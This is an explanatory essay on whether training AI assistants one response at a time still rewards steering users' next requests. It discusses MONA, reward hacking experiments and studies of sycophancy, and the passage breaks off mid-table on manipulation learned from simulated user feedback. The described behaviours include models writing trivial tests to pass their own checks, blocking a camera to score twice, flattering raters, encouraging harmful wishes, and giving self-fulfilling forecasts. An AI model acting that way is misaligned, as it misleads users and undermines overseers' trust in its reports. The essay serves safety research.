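# How AI assistants trained one response at a time can still shape the user's next request

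## How an assistant is trained on one response at a time

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model (a program that produces text piece by piece) that a company has trained further to answer people's messages. The user sends a request, the assistant sends back one response, and the user reads it and writes the next request. In much of this further training, developers score each response separately. The score depends on how good the response looks to whoever scores it, not on how the conversation goes afterwards. This is per-request optimization, which AI safety researchers often call myopic training.

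Next-request shaping is any effect of a response on what the user asks, believes or relies on afterwards, whether or not anyone intended it. Steering is the narrower case of shaping that training has favoured because it raises a score. There is little doubt that shaping happens, but researchers disagree about whether scoring one response at a time leaves room for steering. Much of the disagreement is about where the scores and the next request come from.

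### How a response earns its score

The relevant stage of training is reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the trainers show the model a prompt, the model writes responses, the trainers rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

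A language model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, so running it twice on the same request usually gives two different responses. Trainers use this variation to get several candidate responses to one request. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained a model to write a counsellor's replies to patients. At each of 200 steps, they took 32 conversations and drew 16 candidate replies to each, which gave them 102,400 replies to score in total.

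People could not comfortably rate that many, so a second model usually stands in for them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how developers build it: labelers look at two responses to the same request and say which is better, and a reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. In the usual form, known as the Bradley-Terry model,

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

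Here x is the request, r is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, a labeler is equally likely to prefer either one. If one scores 1 point higher, the chance that the labeler prefers it is about 73%.

Baldo and colleagues then updated the model with a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average score from each response's score. Suppose four responses to one request score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. The average is 0.7, so the update makes the 0.9 response more likely, makes the two 0.6 responses less likely, and leaves the 0.7 response alone. Because the method only compares responses to the same request, the model learns nothing from an easy request on which every response scores 0.9.

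The approval signal is the score a response gets in training from a paid rater, a user or a model that imitates them. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer instead. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used feedback from users of Meta's chatbot, who can attach a heart to a response. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The team trained a reward model on a million examples, with the share of hearts raised to a tenth. Each example included up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the latest request, the response, and whether it got a heart. OpenAI also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please.

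Baldo and colleagues write that developers typically train on one user-facing reply at a time, and Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, make a similar remark about the most widely used training tools. OpenAI's description of its training fits this, though OpenAI mixes many reward signals and does not explain how it applies each one to a long conversation. Per-request optimization is therefore probably a good description of a large part of assistant training, but not of any company's whole process.

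### The per-request objective and the session objective

Per-request optimization looks for the model π that makes this number as large as possible:

J_request(π) = E[ r(x, y) ]

E means an average. The request x comes from a pool that the trainers assembled beforehand, and the response y comes from the model. The request usually includes the earlier conversation, so the model sees the history. But the conversation doesn't continue after the response is scored. The trainers take another item from the pool, and the model's response doesn't change what the pool contains. The essay *Approval directed agents*, an early and similar proposal, describes an agent that estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action and takes the one with the highest expected rating.

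A session objective adds up scores across the conversation:

J_session(π) = E[ r(x₁, y₁) + γ·r(x₂, y₂) + γ²·r(x₃, y₃) + … ]

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later scores count. At γ = 0 every term after the first vanishes and the per-request objective is back. Anything above 0 gives the first response some credit for what follows. (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, set the same two objectives side by side in arguing for the short-sighted one.)

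The two objectives differ at the second request, x₂. Jiang and colleagues model x₂ as a draw from a probability distribution that depends on the whole history and on the assistant's last response, y₁. In practice, a person writes x₂ after reading y₁, so changing y₁ may change both x₂ and how hard it is to answer well.

To train on a session, somebody therefore has to supply x₂. Baldo and colleagues had another language model play the patient for up to four replies, and averaged the scores. *CollabLLM (2025)* likewise describes scoring a response by simulating how the conversation might continue. Jiang and colleagues avoided simulation during training by fitting a model to logged conversations. The model predicts the total score still to come after a given response, and an ordinary single-response optimizer uses that prediction as its reward. Software that handles one response at a time can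 therefore still optimize for the session if the score includes a forecast of the session. Optimization is per-request, in the sense above, only if the score leaves out later responses.

In *OpenAI's Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

### Three routes from a response to the next request

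The simplest way a response can shape the user's next request is by suggesting a follow-up. For example, a user asks what to do with leftover rice, and the response ends by offering a shopping list or a version for the freezer. The user hadn't thought of asking for either, but replies "the shopping list".

Framing, or how a response describes a situation, can affect what the user asks for next. Suppose a user says that a colleague has not answered two emails and asks what to do. If the response talks about being ignored, the user may well ask next for help with a complaint, whereas a response that talks about a busy week might lead the user to ask for a friendly reminder.

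Reliance, the habit of turning to the assistant for judgments or tasks that users could handle themselves, builds more slowly. For example, a user gets help with a difficult condolence note, and it goes well. The next time they need to write something delicate, they ask for a finished message without trying a draft first.

Framing and reliance change the person as well as the topic. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this with a user state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the assistant's actions can alter. The same person can then score the same response differently, depending on what the assistant did earlier.

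Training on single responses can make an assistant either more or less likely to suggest the user's next request. In the counselling experiment, a model trained on the reward model alone tended to end its replies with a question offering two options. At Meta, the models trained for hearts asked roughly half as many closing follow-up questions as the baseline. Both results can be explained without assuming that the models planned ahead, because clinicians' preferences and users' hearts rewarded different endings. Option-style questions also appeared in the counselling work when Baldo and colleagues trained over several turns instead of one.

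### Effect, selection and aim

Discussions of assistants that "steer" people often run together three claims that need different evidence:

- The response affects the next request. This is a claim about users, and an experimenter can test it by giving similar users different responses and comparing what they ask.
- Training favoured the response for that effect. This is a claim about where the score came from, and the test is to change the training and see whether the behaviour changes with it.
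- The model aims at the effect. This is a claim about how the trained model produces its behaviour.

In the Meta experiment, Han and colleagues found that the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version they trained most heavily to earn heart reactions. A goodbye presumably makes another request less likely, so the claim about users seems safe enough.

The claim about training is less certain. Users tend to leave hearts as they close a conversation, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. Perhaps people who were leaving anyway left hearts on messages that also contained "bye", in which case the word's effect on the next request didn't contribute to the hearts. Or perhaps the goodbye itself prompted people to end the conversation warmly, and this influence was part of why they left a heart. The correlation fits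 both explanations. The first seems simpler, but only an experiment that inserted goodbyes at random would settle the question.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reserves the word "intent" for a system that one can understand as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. One test it discusses is whether the system adapts when its actions stop having their usual effect. The Meta model does badly on that test, because it said goodbye turn after turn to a user who kept typing gibberish and plainly was not leaving. That looks much more like a habit than a plan to end the conversation.

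A behaviour can also appear without being rewarded. Language models learn from human writing, which contains a lot of flattery and leading questions.

### When an incentive is present, revealed or pursued

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses separate terms for what the score rewards, what the learning method tends to produce and what the trained model does. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the score. It is revealed if the learning method, given enough capacity and training, would produce the behaviour more often than chance; otherwise it is hidden. It is pursued if the trained model shows the behaviour.

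A model may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it is too small, because it had too little data, or by chance, so good behaviour in a test does not prove that the incentive was hidden. The behaviour may also occur by accident when the incentive is hidden. "Pursued" describes only what the model does and implies nothing about its aims.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks whether a business plan for a café is ready to show the bank. Response A answers in full and points out that the cash forecast leaves out three months of rent. The user approves, and then asks for a rebuilt forecast, which is hard to do well. Response B tells the user that the plan is impressive and offers to write a cover letter. The user is nearly as pleased and accepts the offer, and cover letters are easy. With invented approval scores:

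| | Approval now | Approval for the next response | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A (full answer) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| Response B (flattery and an easy follow-up) | 0.78 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

Per-request optimization compares 0.80 with 0.78 and picks A. In a group of these two responses, the average is 0.79, so A gets a small push up and B an equal push down. If the scores for both requests are added together, B ranks higher. The average total is 1.54, and B gets a push up of 0.14. Even a small weight on the second request is enough to favor B. With a discount factor γ, B wins when 0.78 + 0.90γ exceeds 0.80 + 0.60γ, which happens once γ passes 1/15, or about 0.07.

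There is therefore an incentive for B when both requests are counted. Per-request training hides it because the comparison between A and B never includes the 0.90. Even if the cover-letter request were later added to the training pool, the update would compare responses to that request only with one another and would give no credit to the flattery that prompted it.

Researchers disagree about how closely this table resembles real training. Farquhar and colleagues, like the earlier essay *Partial Agency*, argue that leaving the 0.90 out of the update removes the incentive to favour B for its effect on the next request. Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that a single response can earn a higher score by influencing the person who then scores it. Flattery may therefore lift B's 0.78 above A's 0.80 even when the update doesn't count the next request. Others, supported by simulations by Krueger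 and colleagues, argue that the 0.90 still affects training when developers choose between model versions by their results over many requests, or retrain a model on requests it helped to produce.

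## The case that per-request training removes the reason to steer

In the café example, per-request training favoured the honest response because the update did not count the easy cover letter request that flattery would have led to. Some AI safety researchers recommend short-sighted training for this reason. Their argument began as an abstract proposal about how an AI system should choose its actions, and a theorem and some experiments now support it.

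### Approval-directed agents

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out this proposal in his 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*, calling the agent Arthur and the overseer Hugh. Arthur takes the action Hugh would rate highest after thinking about it at length. Christiano accepted that this action may not be the best one. In chess, for example, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when other moves are actually better.

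This limits Arthur to actions Hugh can recognise as good, but Christiano expected it to make failures milder. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does careless work and Hugh soon notices. An agent with a badly specified goal would have a reason to hide the problem, because correction would interfere with that goal.

A later version of the proposal looks a lot like assistant training. The system usually acts without review, but a human operator scores a small random sample of its actions from −1 to 1. Training favours individual actions that would score well if reviewed, and an action gets no credit for setting up a high score later.

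Steven Byrnes, in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), explains why an act-based approval-directed agent would have little reason to manipulate people. IDA is a training scheme that Christiano hoped would produce these agents, though Byrnes doubts it would work. For an agent seeking the best possible future evaluation from a human, brainwashing that human is a good plan. But if the human judges the plan today, before any brainwashing, it scores badly. Byrnes leaves two problems open. Nobody can inspect billions of plans, so a learned imitation of the human has to judge them, and it may make mistakes. The human may also not understand a plan well enough to judge it.

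Assistant training fits this picture only partly, since a rater scores a response after reading it, and so after any influence it has had.

### Where the credit for an easier request goes

Abram Demski's essay *Partial Agency* explains why a learning method might fail to find a steering strategy that would raise the total score. Demski imagines a neural network that learns to answer questions one at a time, where its answer to one question could make a later question easier.

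Suppose a network answers the first question slightly worse in a way that makes the second much easier to answer well. Training on the first answer weakens whatever made it worse. Training on the second strengthens whatever answers that question well, which need not be whatever made it easy. The manipulative habit is therefore weakened, while other parts of the network are strengthened because of its effects. Demski compares those other parts to parasites and expects the habit to lose out to parts that just answer the first question better. Reinforcement learning over a whole session is different because it explicitly assigns credit for later scores to earlier actions.

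Demski allows that manipulation can grow if the same part of the network happens both to make the second question easy and to exploit that ease. Demski thinks this is fragile, because any other part that can give the easy answer equally well also gets some of the credit.

The exception looks even narrower when updates compare responses only to the same request. Suppose one internal tendency, warmth, produces both the flattery about the café plan and a gushing style in cover letters. On the first request, the flattering response scores 0.78 against 0.80, which gives warmth a push of −0.01. On the second, a gushing letter scores 0.92 and a plain one 0.88, which gives it a push of +0.02. The pushes add up to +0.01, so flattery becomes more common. This doesn't depend on the cover letter being an easy request, because warmth would get the same push if the request were hard and the two letters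 scored 0.62 and 0.58. Shared circuitry can therefore spread flattery from one kind of request to another without training rewarding flattery for leading users to make easy requests.

Demski's other exception is an inner optimizer, a part of the trained network that searches for ways to reach some goal. It could run the whole strategy itself, so the same structure would bear the loss and receive the gain. Other parts would have difficulty taking a share of the gain because they would lack the information to exploit its plans. An inner optimizer might also give short-sighted answers throughout training while having longer-term aims. Demski presents the whole argument as rough intuition and asks whether anyone can formalize it.

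### What MONA rewards

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the approval idea into a training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). They designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through an undesired strategy that takes at least two steps to work.

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the session objective, which adds later rewards to the immediate one. MONA drops the later rewards and adds a forecast, so in a situation sᵢ it looks for the action aᵢ that maximizes

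rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the non-myopic approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. A person, a hand-written rule or another AI model can supply the estimate. To run the method, developers split each recorded sequence into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and apply the usual update.

In the café example, an overseer might give response A an extra 0.10 because a plan that includes the missing rent will hold up better at the bank. A then beats B by 0.90 to 0.78. The extra score gives the model some guidance about the future, but that guidance reflects only the overseer's view of it.

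The overseer has to judge how useful the action looks before seeing what follows. The hacking returned when Farquhar and colleagues let approval depend on outcomes.

The MONA paper also proves that good forecasts can make up for the short horizon. If the approval equals the reward that an optimal policy would go on to collect, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals what some expert would go on to collect, MONA does at least as well as the expert. But "optimal" here means optimal by the measured reward, which may not match what is good for the user. An overseer who perfectly forecast the café assistant's later approval scores would add 0.60 to A and 0.90 to B, and B would win, so the overseer has to forecast what is good for the user instead.

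MONA's developers consider ordinary chatbot training, in which people rate single responses, similar to MONA and think it avoids multi-step reward hacking in the same way. If they are right, the argument for MONA also applies to the assistants people already use.

### The influence diagram and the theorem

To make the claim precise, Farquhar and colleagues draw a causal influence diagram. It has a node for each decision, situation and reward, and arrows showing what affects what. Some of the nodes are utilities, the quantities the decision-maker is supposed to maximize.

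*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for whether a decision D has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X, which means roughly that the decision-maker could do better by controlling X. The incentive exists if and only if a path of arrows in the causal diagram runs from D through X to a utility U.

In a causal diagram of ordinary reinforcement learning, arrows run from the current action to the situation it creates, from there to every later situation, and from each later situation to its reward. All those rewards are utilities, the quantities the agent is supposed to maximize, so the agent has a control incentive over the later situations and their rewards. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval for the current action are utilities. The current action still affects later situations, but the arrows from those situations no longer lead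 to a utility.

Theorem 3.1 in the MONA paper states that, when taking action aᵢ, a MONA agent has a control incentive on sᵢ, rᴵᵢ and rᴬᵢ, but not on any later situation or reward. For an assistant, one can read sᵢ as the conversation including the new response, and sᵢ₊₁ as the conversation after the user replies. On this reading, the model has no control incentive on the user's next request, but it does have one on the approval for its current response. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this includes an incentive to make a human rater think that the action will turn out well.

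The proof is short and depends mostly on what the diagram assumes. If the user's next message were used to score the current response, the diagram would have an arrow from the next request to a utility, and the incentive to steer would return. The diagram also leaves out any later training on requests that the model helped to produce.

Recommender systems have a similar problem. A recommender that maximizes clicks has a control incentive over users' opinions, because opinions affect clicks. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. The recommender would still have an incentive to offer content the user likes, but none to change the user's opinions. Farquhar and colleagues call this approach a special case of MONA. But *Discovering Agents* (2022) warns that it may fail if developers build the user model from past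 users' clicks, because the predictions then depend on how people react to recommended content.

Removing the incentive to steer users also doesn't stop a system from influencing them. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) removed that incentive in a recommender simulation built by Krueger and colleagues. Users' preferences still shifted, though less than before. Seeing one topic more often made preferences drift faster, and an accurate recommender often shows people their favourite topics. An assistant might narrow what people ask about in the same way, just by being good at the subjects they bring to it.

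### The experiments

The MONA experiment closest to a conversation had two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The model got a short programming problem and first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the expected output. A fixed copy of Gemini scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The model then wrote a program. The score for this step was the share of the model's tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length.

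The tests went into the prompt for the second step, so the model was writing part of its own next request. Both training methods used the same scores. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning gave the test-writing step credit for the program's later score, and MONA did not.

Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds. After about 500 training steps, the model under ordinary reinforcement learning typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model called Python's sorting function. Its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on tests the researchers had held back. Both models tried the cheating strategy during training, so the MONA model didn't avoid it merely because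 it had never come across it.

The prompt told Gemini to be a bad programmer because the model was already good at such problems and the researchers wanted to leave room for improvement. They believe this instruction subtly affected what the model explored.

The other main experiment used a simulated four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want one box in the hole, and the camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes in and earn about twice as many points.

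The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to block the camera. The agent trained with MONA, using approval from an ideal policy that pushes in only one box, did the task as intended and earned roughly half as much measured reward. When Farquhar and colleagues let the agent optimize over more steps, it blocked the camera more often. But when they added noise to the approval, the agent needed to optimize over more steps to do the task reliably.

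The MONA paper also tests the method on an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the habit in about as many steps as a new agent needs to learn the task. This is good evidence for the incentive argument, because the agent already knew the trick and could have kept using it. Similarly, in an experiment on loan decisions, ordinary reinforcement learning found a strategy that spanned two steps, and MONA did not.

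The result was less clear in an auction game that they left out of the main results. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach two bidders to take turns winning at very low prices. The bidders tried various ways of coordinating, which raised their rewards. But the bidders settled on bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA, so long-horizon training doesn't always find the strategy it would reward.

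In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) confirmed the original contrast in the camera world from the released data. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with approval from small trained classifiers, which are closer to what a developer would really have.

| Training in the camera world | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
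| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is very weak evidence of safety. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. With more training, learned approval might prove safe and useful, or the hacking might return.

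None of these experiments included a person whose next request could change. They show that, with the same scores, whether training passes credit backwards can determine whether a model learns to rig its own next task. This is the main claim in the argument about steering, and it held in the settings where models learned to cheat under ordinary training.

### Ngo's objections and Shah's replies

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that short-horizon training has large drawbacks and no clear safety benefit. Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, replied at length. Farquhar and colleagues cite Ngo's criticism.

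Ngo objects that short-horizon training makes the trainer predict results that could simply be observed. If an agent sends an email, a long-horizon trainer can wait for the reply before rewarding it, while a short-horizon trainer has to decide immediately whether the email was a good idea. Training the Go program AlphaGo this way would have required people to understand the advantages of each move, which Ngo thinks would have delayed it by years or decades. Shah answered that somebody has to predict long-term effects anyway, since no one can wait 100 years to reward an action. Shah would rather have people make those predictions than an agent whose idea of a good outcome they can't yet trust.

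Ngo also argued that training on short horizons need not produce short-sighted reasoning. Suppose the approval for an action equals all the reward that the best policy could collect afterwards. A model then scores well by working out long-run consequences, just as it would under ordinary reinforcement learning. In fact, for any approval function M there is a reward function R that favours the same behaviour over a long horizon:

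R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in it.

Shah agreed that short-horizon training probably doesn't lead to short-sighted reasoning, but thought its main benefit was that small mistakes in approval are unlikely to encourage catastrophic behaviour, while small mistakes in a long-horizon reward can. Shah gave the example of an AI that went round in circles in a boat-racing game because circling earned points. A person approving each action would not have approved of this.

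Judging by the café numbers, Ngo's formula is correct but doesn't help the objection much. With γ = 1, the matching long-horizon reward is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 for response A and 0.78 − 0.90 = −0.12 for response B. R has to subtract the ease of the next request from each response's score. Developers are very unlikely to write such a reward by accident, so the long-horizon training they do could still favour B.

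Ngo's argument about manipulation is harder to answer. It concerns a hypothetical agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time, with a supervisor approving each paragraph. The agent plans a bestseller that also contains pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book, and a detailed enough prediction will contain the propaganda and may persuade the supervisor. A vaguer prediction would be safer, but Ngo doubts it would be good enough to train a capable agent.

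Shah answered that the supervisor could be more capable than the agent, for instance with help from other AI systems, and that people often approve of things without forecasting their consequences. Most people reject killing one person to give their organs to five others, and Shah doubts that they reach that judgment by predicting outcomes. By the end, Ngo broadly accepted Shah's summary of the crux, which was whether people can give useful approval without estimating how good the consequences will be.

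How much an assistant can exploit its raters' forecasts probably depends on what the raters are asked to do. A rater who checks whether a response answers the question correctly makes almost no forecast, so the model has little to exploit. Asking raters to judge how well the response will serve the user next month gives the model better guidance, but also more to exploit.

The timing of the rating matters too. Shah suggested that a supervisor could watch a whole sequence of actions and then approve or disapprove of each one. Ngo pointed out that the early actions could then manipulate the supervisor into approving them. Shah agreed that anyone worried about manipulation over a certain number of actions should have the supervisor judge before the sequence gets that long. The same problem arises when a rater reads a whole conversation before scoring its first response.

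### What MONA's authors concede

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, where a chatbot wins approval for a response by telling users what they already believe. In the programming experiment, a model could cheat within the second step by writing code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that one-step hacks are usually easier to detect and prevent, if developers keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately.

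Proponents of this case also accept that a model may pursue strategies that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. If developers succeed in giving a model a "character", that character may have plans of its own. For example, a model with the personality of a devoted companion might keep bringing the conversation back to the user's loneliness over many turns, even though it was never rewarded for doing so. Theorem 3.1 can't rule this out because it describes the training objective, not what the model has picked up elsewhere.

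The MONA paper also expected a performance cost and did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025. It was concerned with much more capable systems, whose strategies people might not be able to follow.

Finally, a model can learn a multi-step hack if the first step happens to score well on its own. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such hacks, because long strategies that look good and end badly are hard to find by luck. That seems right for elaborate schemes like blocking a camera, but it is less reassuring for chatbots, which can shape the next request simply by ending a response with an attractive offer. If users like the offer, per-request training will reinforce it for that reason alone, and easier requests will follow as a side effect.

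## The case that approval for one response already rewards steering

Training a model only on approval for its current response still gives it an incentive to influence that approval, because users score the response after reading it. If reading the response changes how a user judges, the user brings that changed judgment to both the score and the next request.

### How flattery can win on the first score

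In the café example, the honest response A beat the flattering response B by 0.80 to 0.78. Suppose the flattery works slightly better, so the user believes the plan is ready and gives B 0.82. The average is now 0.81, so per-request training pushes B up by 0.01 and A down by 0.01. As before, the user then makes the easy request for a cover letter. Training now favors B even though it still doesn't count the 0.90 that the cover letter will earn.

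The formula for the per-request objective wrote the score as r(x, y), as if the person scoring stayed the same. If the response moves the user from state θ to state θ′, the score that reaches training is

r_θ′(x, y)

By the standards the user had before reading, B might deserve 0.78. By the standards they have afterwards, it gets 0.82.

This is compatible with the MONA theorem, which rules out an incentive to control the next request but not an incentive to control the current approval. Here, believing that the plan is ready makes the user both rate B highly and ask for a cover letter. Training reinforces responses that create this belief because the belief raises the score, and that is enough to count as steering.

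A simpler possible explanation for the same numbers is that the user just enjoys compliments and would have given B 0.82 without believing them. In that case, the response exploits a taste the user already had, and any effect on the next request is a by-product. The training update is identical in both cases, so a researcher would have to measure the user's beliefs before and after the response to tell them apart.

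It also matters who gives the score. A user with a thumbs-up button sees only B. A paid rater who compares A and B side by side has read about the missing rent, so B's praise will probably persuade the rater less.

### A user whose standards can change

Carroll and colleagues added a changeable person to the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. The standard model, called a Markov decision process, has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for which situation follows each action, and one reward function. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the user state θ, with a separate reward function R_θ for each state. The rule for what happens next becomes

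T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The transition probability is the probability that action a, taken in situation s with the person in state θ, leads to situation s′ and leaves the person in state θ′. Because the person's scores depend on θ, a developer has to choose which state's scores to add up. Real-time reward scores each step using the person's state at that step, while final reward scores every step using their state at the end.

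In one example, an AI system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown them at −100. Once they have won him over, he rates them at +100. If the system does nothing, he goes back to his natural state. Taking inaction to be worth 0, a system that shows Bob conspiracy theories at every step earns these totals:

| Steps counted | Real-time reward | Final reward |
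|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | 0 | +200 |
| 3 | +100 | +300 |

Under real-time reward, influencing Bob loses 100 reward once, breaks even over two steps and produces a net gain over three or more, so a system that counts only one step has no reason to do it. In an endless conversation with discount factor γ, influencing him produces a net gain when γ is above ½. Under final reward, it produces a gain even over one step, because Bob would have objected before he was influenced, but he only gives a score afterwards.

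Carroll and colleagues liken the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings to final reward, since people judge each response after reading it. They suggest that this may explain why such models flatter raters, sound authoritative or hide information. They also list this training as an example of a one-step objective, but warn that it is often hard to tell whether a system is truly myopic.

The example is much more extreme than an ordinary conversation, because one reply will rarely turn anybody into a conspiracy theorist. But the effect doesn't need to be large, since a rise of 0.04 was enough to reverse the ranking in the café example.

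Part of the disagreement with MONA's developers is about definitions. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every best policy makes the person develop differently than they would with a system that does nothing. This definition includes side effects, so the previous section's accurate recommender, which shifted people's tastes just by showing them their favourite topics, would count if every equally good policy also changed their tastes. Under the causal-diagram definition, the recommender has an incentive to influence people only if their changed tastes affect its score.

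### What changing the horizon does

For some kinds of influence, a short horizon makes things worse. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more engagement now but makes users trust the recommendations less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clickbait gets 10 units of engagement from a trusting user and 3 from a disillusioned one, while a plain headline gets 6 and 2. A recommender that always uses clickbait beats one that never does by 10 to 6 over one step and by 13 to 12 over two, but loses by 16 to 18 over three. A recommender that looks only one step ahead will keep choosing clickbait even after the user is disillusioned, because 3 is still more than 2. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

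Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether to shorten the horizon or lengthen it. Carroll and colleagues reconcile them by separating three effects of a shorter horizon:

- It makes fewer kinds of influence possible. If a manipulation takes five steps, a system trained over three steps can't carry it out during training.
- It makes some influence less worthwhile, because there is less time to recover the initial cost. This is what happens to Bob under real-time reward.
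- It hides the later costs of influence, as with clickbait.

They also prove a theorem about the second effect. It covers a simplified world in which the person has two states and can't return to the first after influence. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step in the long run. If

r̄(after influence) − r̄(best without influence) > ε

for some positive ε, then a long enough horizon creates an incentive to influence the person. The reason is that a one-off cost matters less and less as the conversation gets longer. For example, a response that loses 0.30 in approval now but gains 0.02 on every later response breaks even after 15 more responses.

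Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive for influence. They also compare eight possible training objectives and find flaws in all of them. Their conclusion about horizons rests on simple constructed examples, which are enough to refute a general guarantee but don't show how common the problem is. It is compatible with the case for MONA, since a short horizon does remove the kinds of influence that are rewarded only later.

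### Answers that make themselves true

An answer can also earn a higher score by changing the facts it is about. Proper scoring rules, a standard way to reward honest forecasting, give forecasters the best expected score when they report what they really believe. This assumes the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) drop this assumption in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

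In their example, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability after publication is

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast is honest if it is still right after people have read it, so that f(p) = p. The three honest forecasts here are 10%, 60% and 90%.

Suppose a quadratic rule scores the AI's forecast by doubling the probability it gave to what happened and then subtracting the sum of the squares of both forecast probabilities. The expected score is 0.82 for an honest forecast of 10% or 90%, and 0.52 for an honest forecast of 60%. If the AI announces that a run is certain, the true probability rises to 94.6% and the expected score to 0.892, which is higher than for any other forecast. An AI that maximized only this one score would therefore make a slightly false prediction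 that nearly guarantees a bank run, even though it could have honestly predicted 10%.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never an honest one. For yes-or-no questions, they can design a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like, but no rule can do this in general for questions with three or more outcomes.

Demski, whose argument about credit supports short-sighted training, accepts this limit. Strict myopia rules out accepting a lower score on one answer to get a higher score on a later one. It still allows self-fulfilling answers, because the gain comes on the answer itself. For example, an assistant might tell a user that the cash forecast will be too hard for them to do alone. The discouraged user gives up, asks the assistant to do it, and concludes that the assistant was right.

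The training method can make a difference. Oesterheld and colleagues also describe methods that hold the outcome fixed while they adjust the forecast, then let the world respond and repeat. Under suitable conditions, these methods lead to honest forecasts. In the bank example, a forecast that starts at 50% drifts down to an honest 10%, and one that starts at 70% drifts up to an honest 90%. The starting point determines the result, regardless of which forecast scores best.

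In reinforcement learning on user approval, a response can influence the user before the user scores it. The model tries several responses, each of which may affect its reader differently, and training reinforces whichever gets the highest score after that effect. Using a reward model doesn't remove the problem if it learned from scores people gave after reading the responses.

### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

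Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of whether approval training teaches manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users.

Another language model played the user and rated each response from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They then updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individual examples labeled good or bad and doesn't need paired comparisons. They collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

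They built four settings, with about 128,000 opening prompts in all:

| Setting | Assistant turns | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | To encourage harmful wishes, such as returning to drugs |
| Political questions | 1 | To agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |
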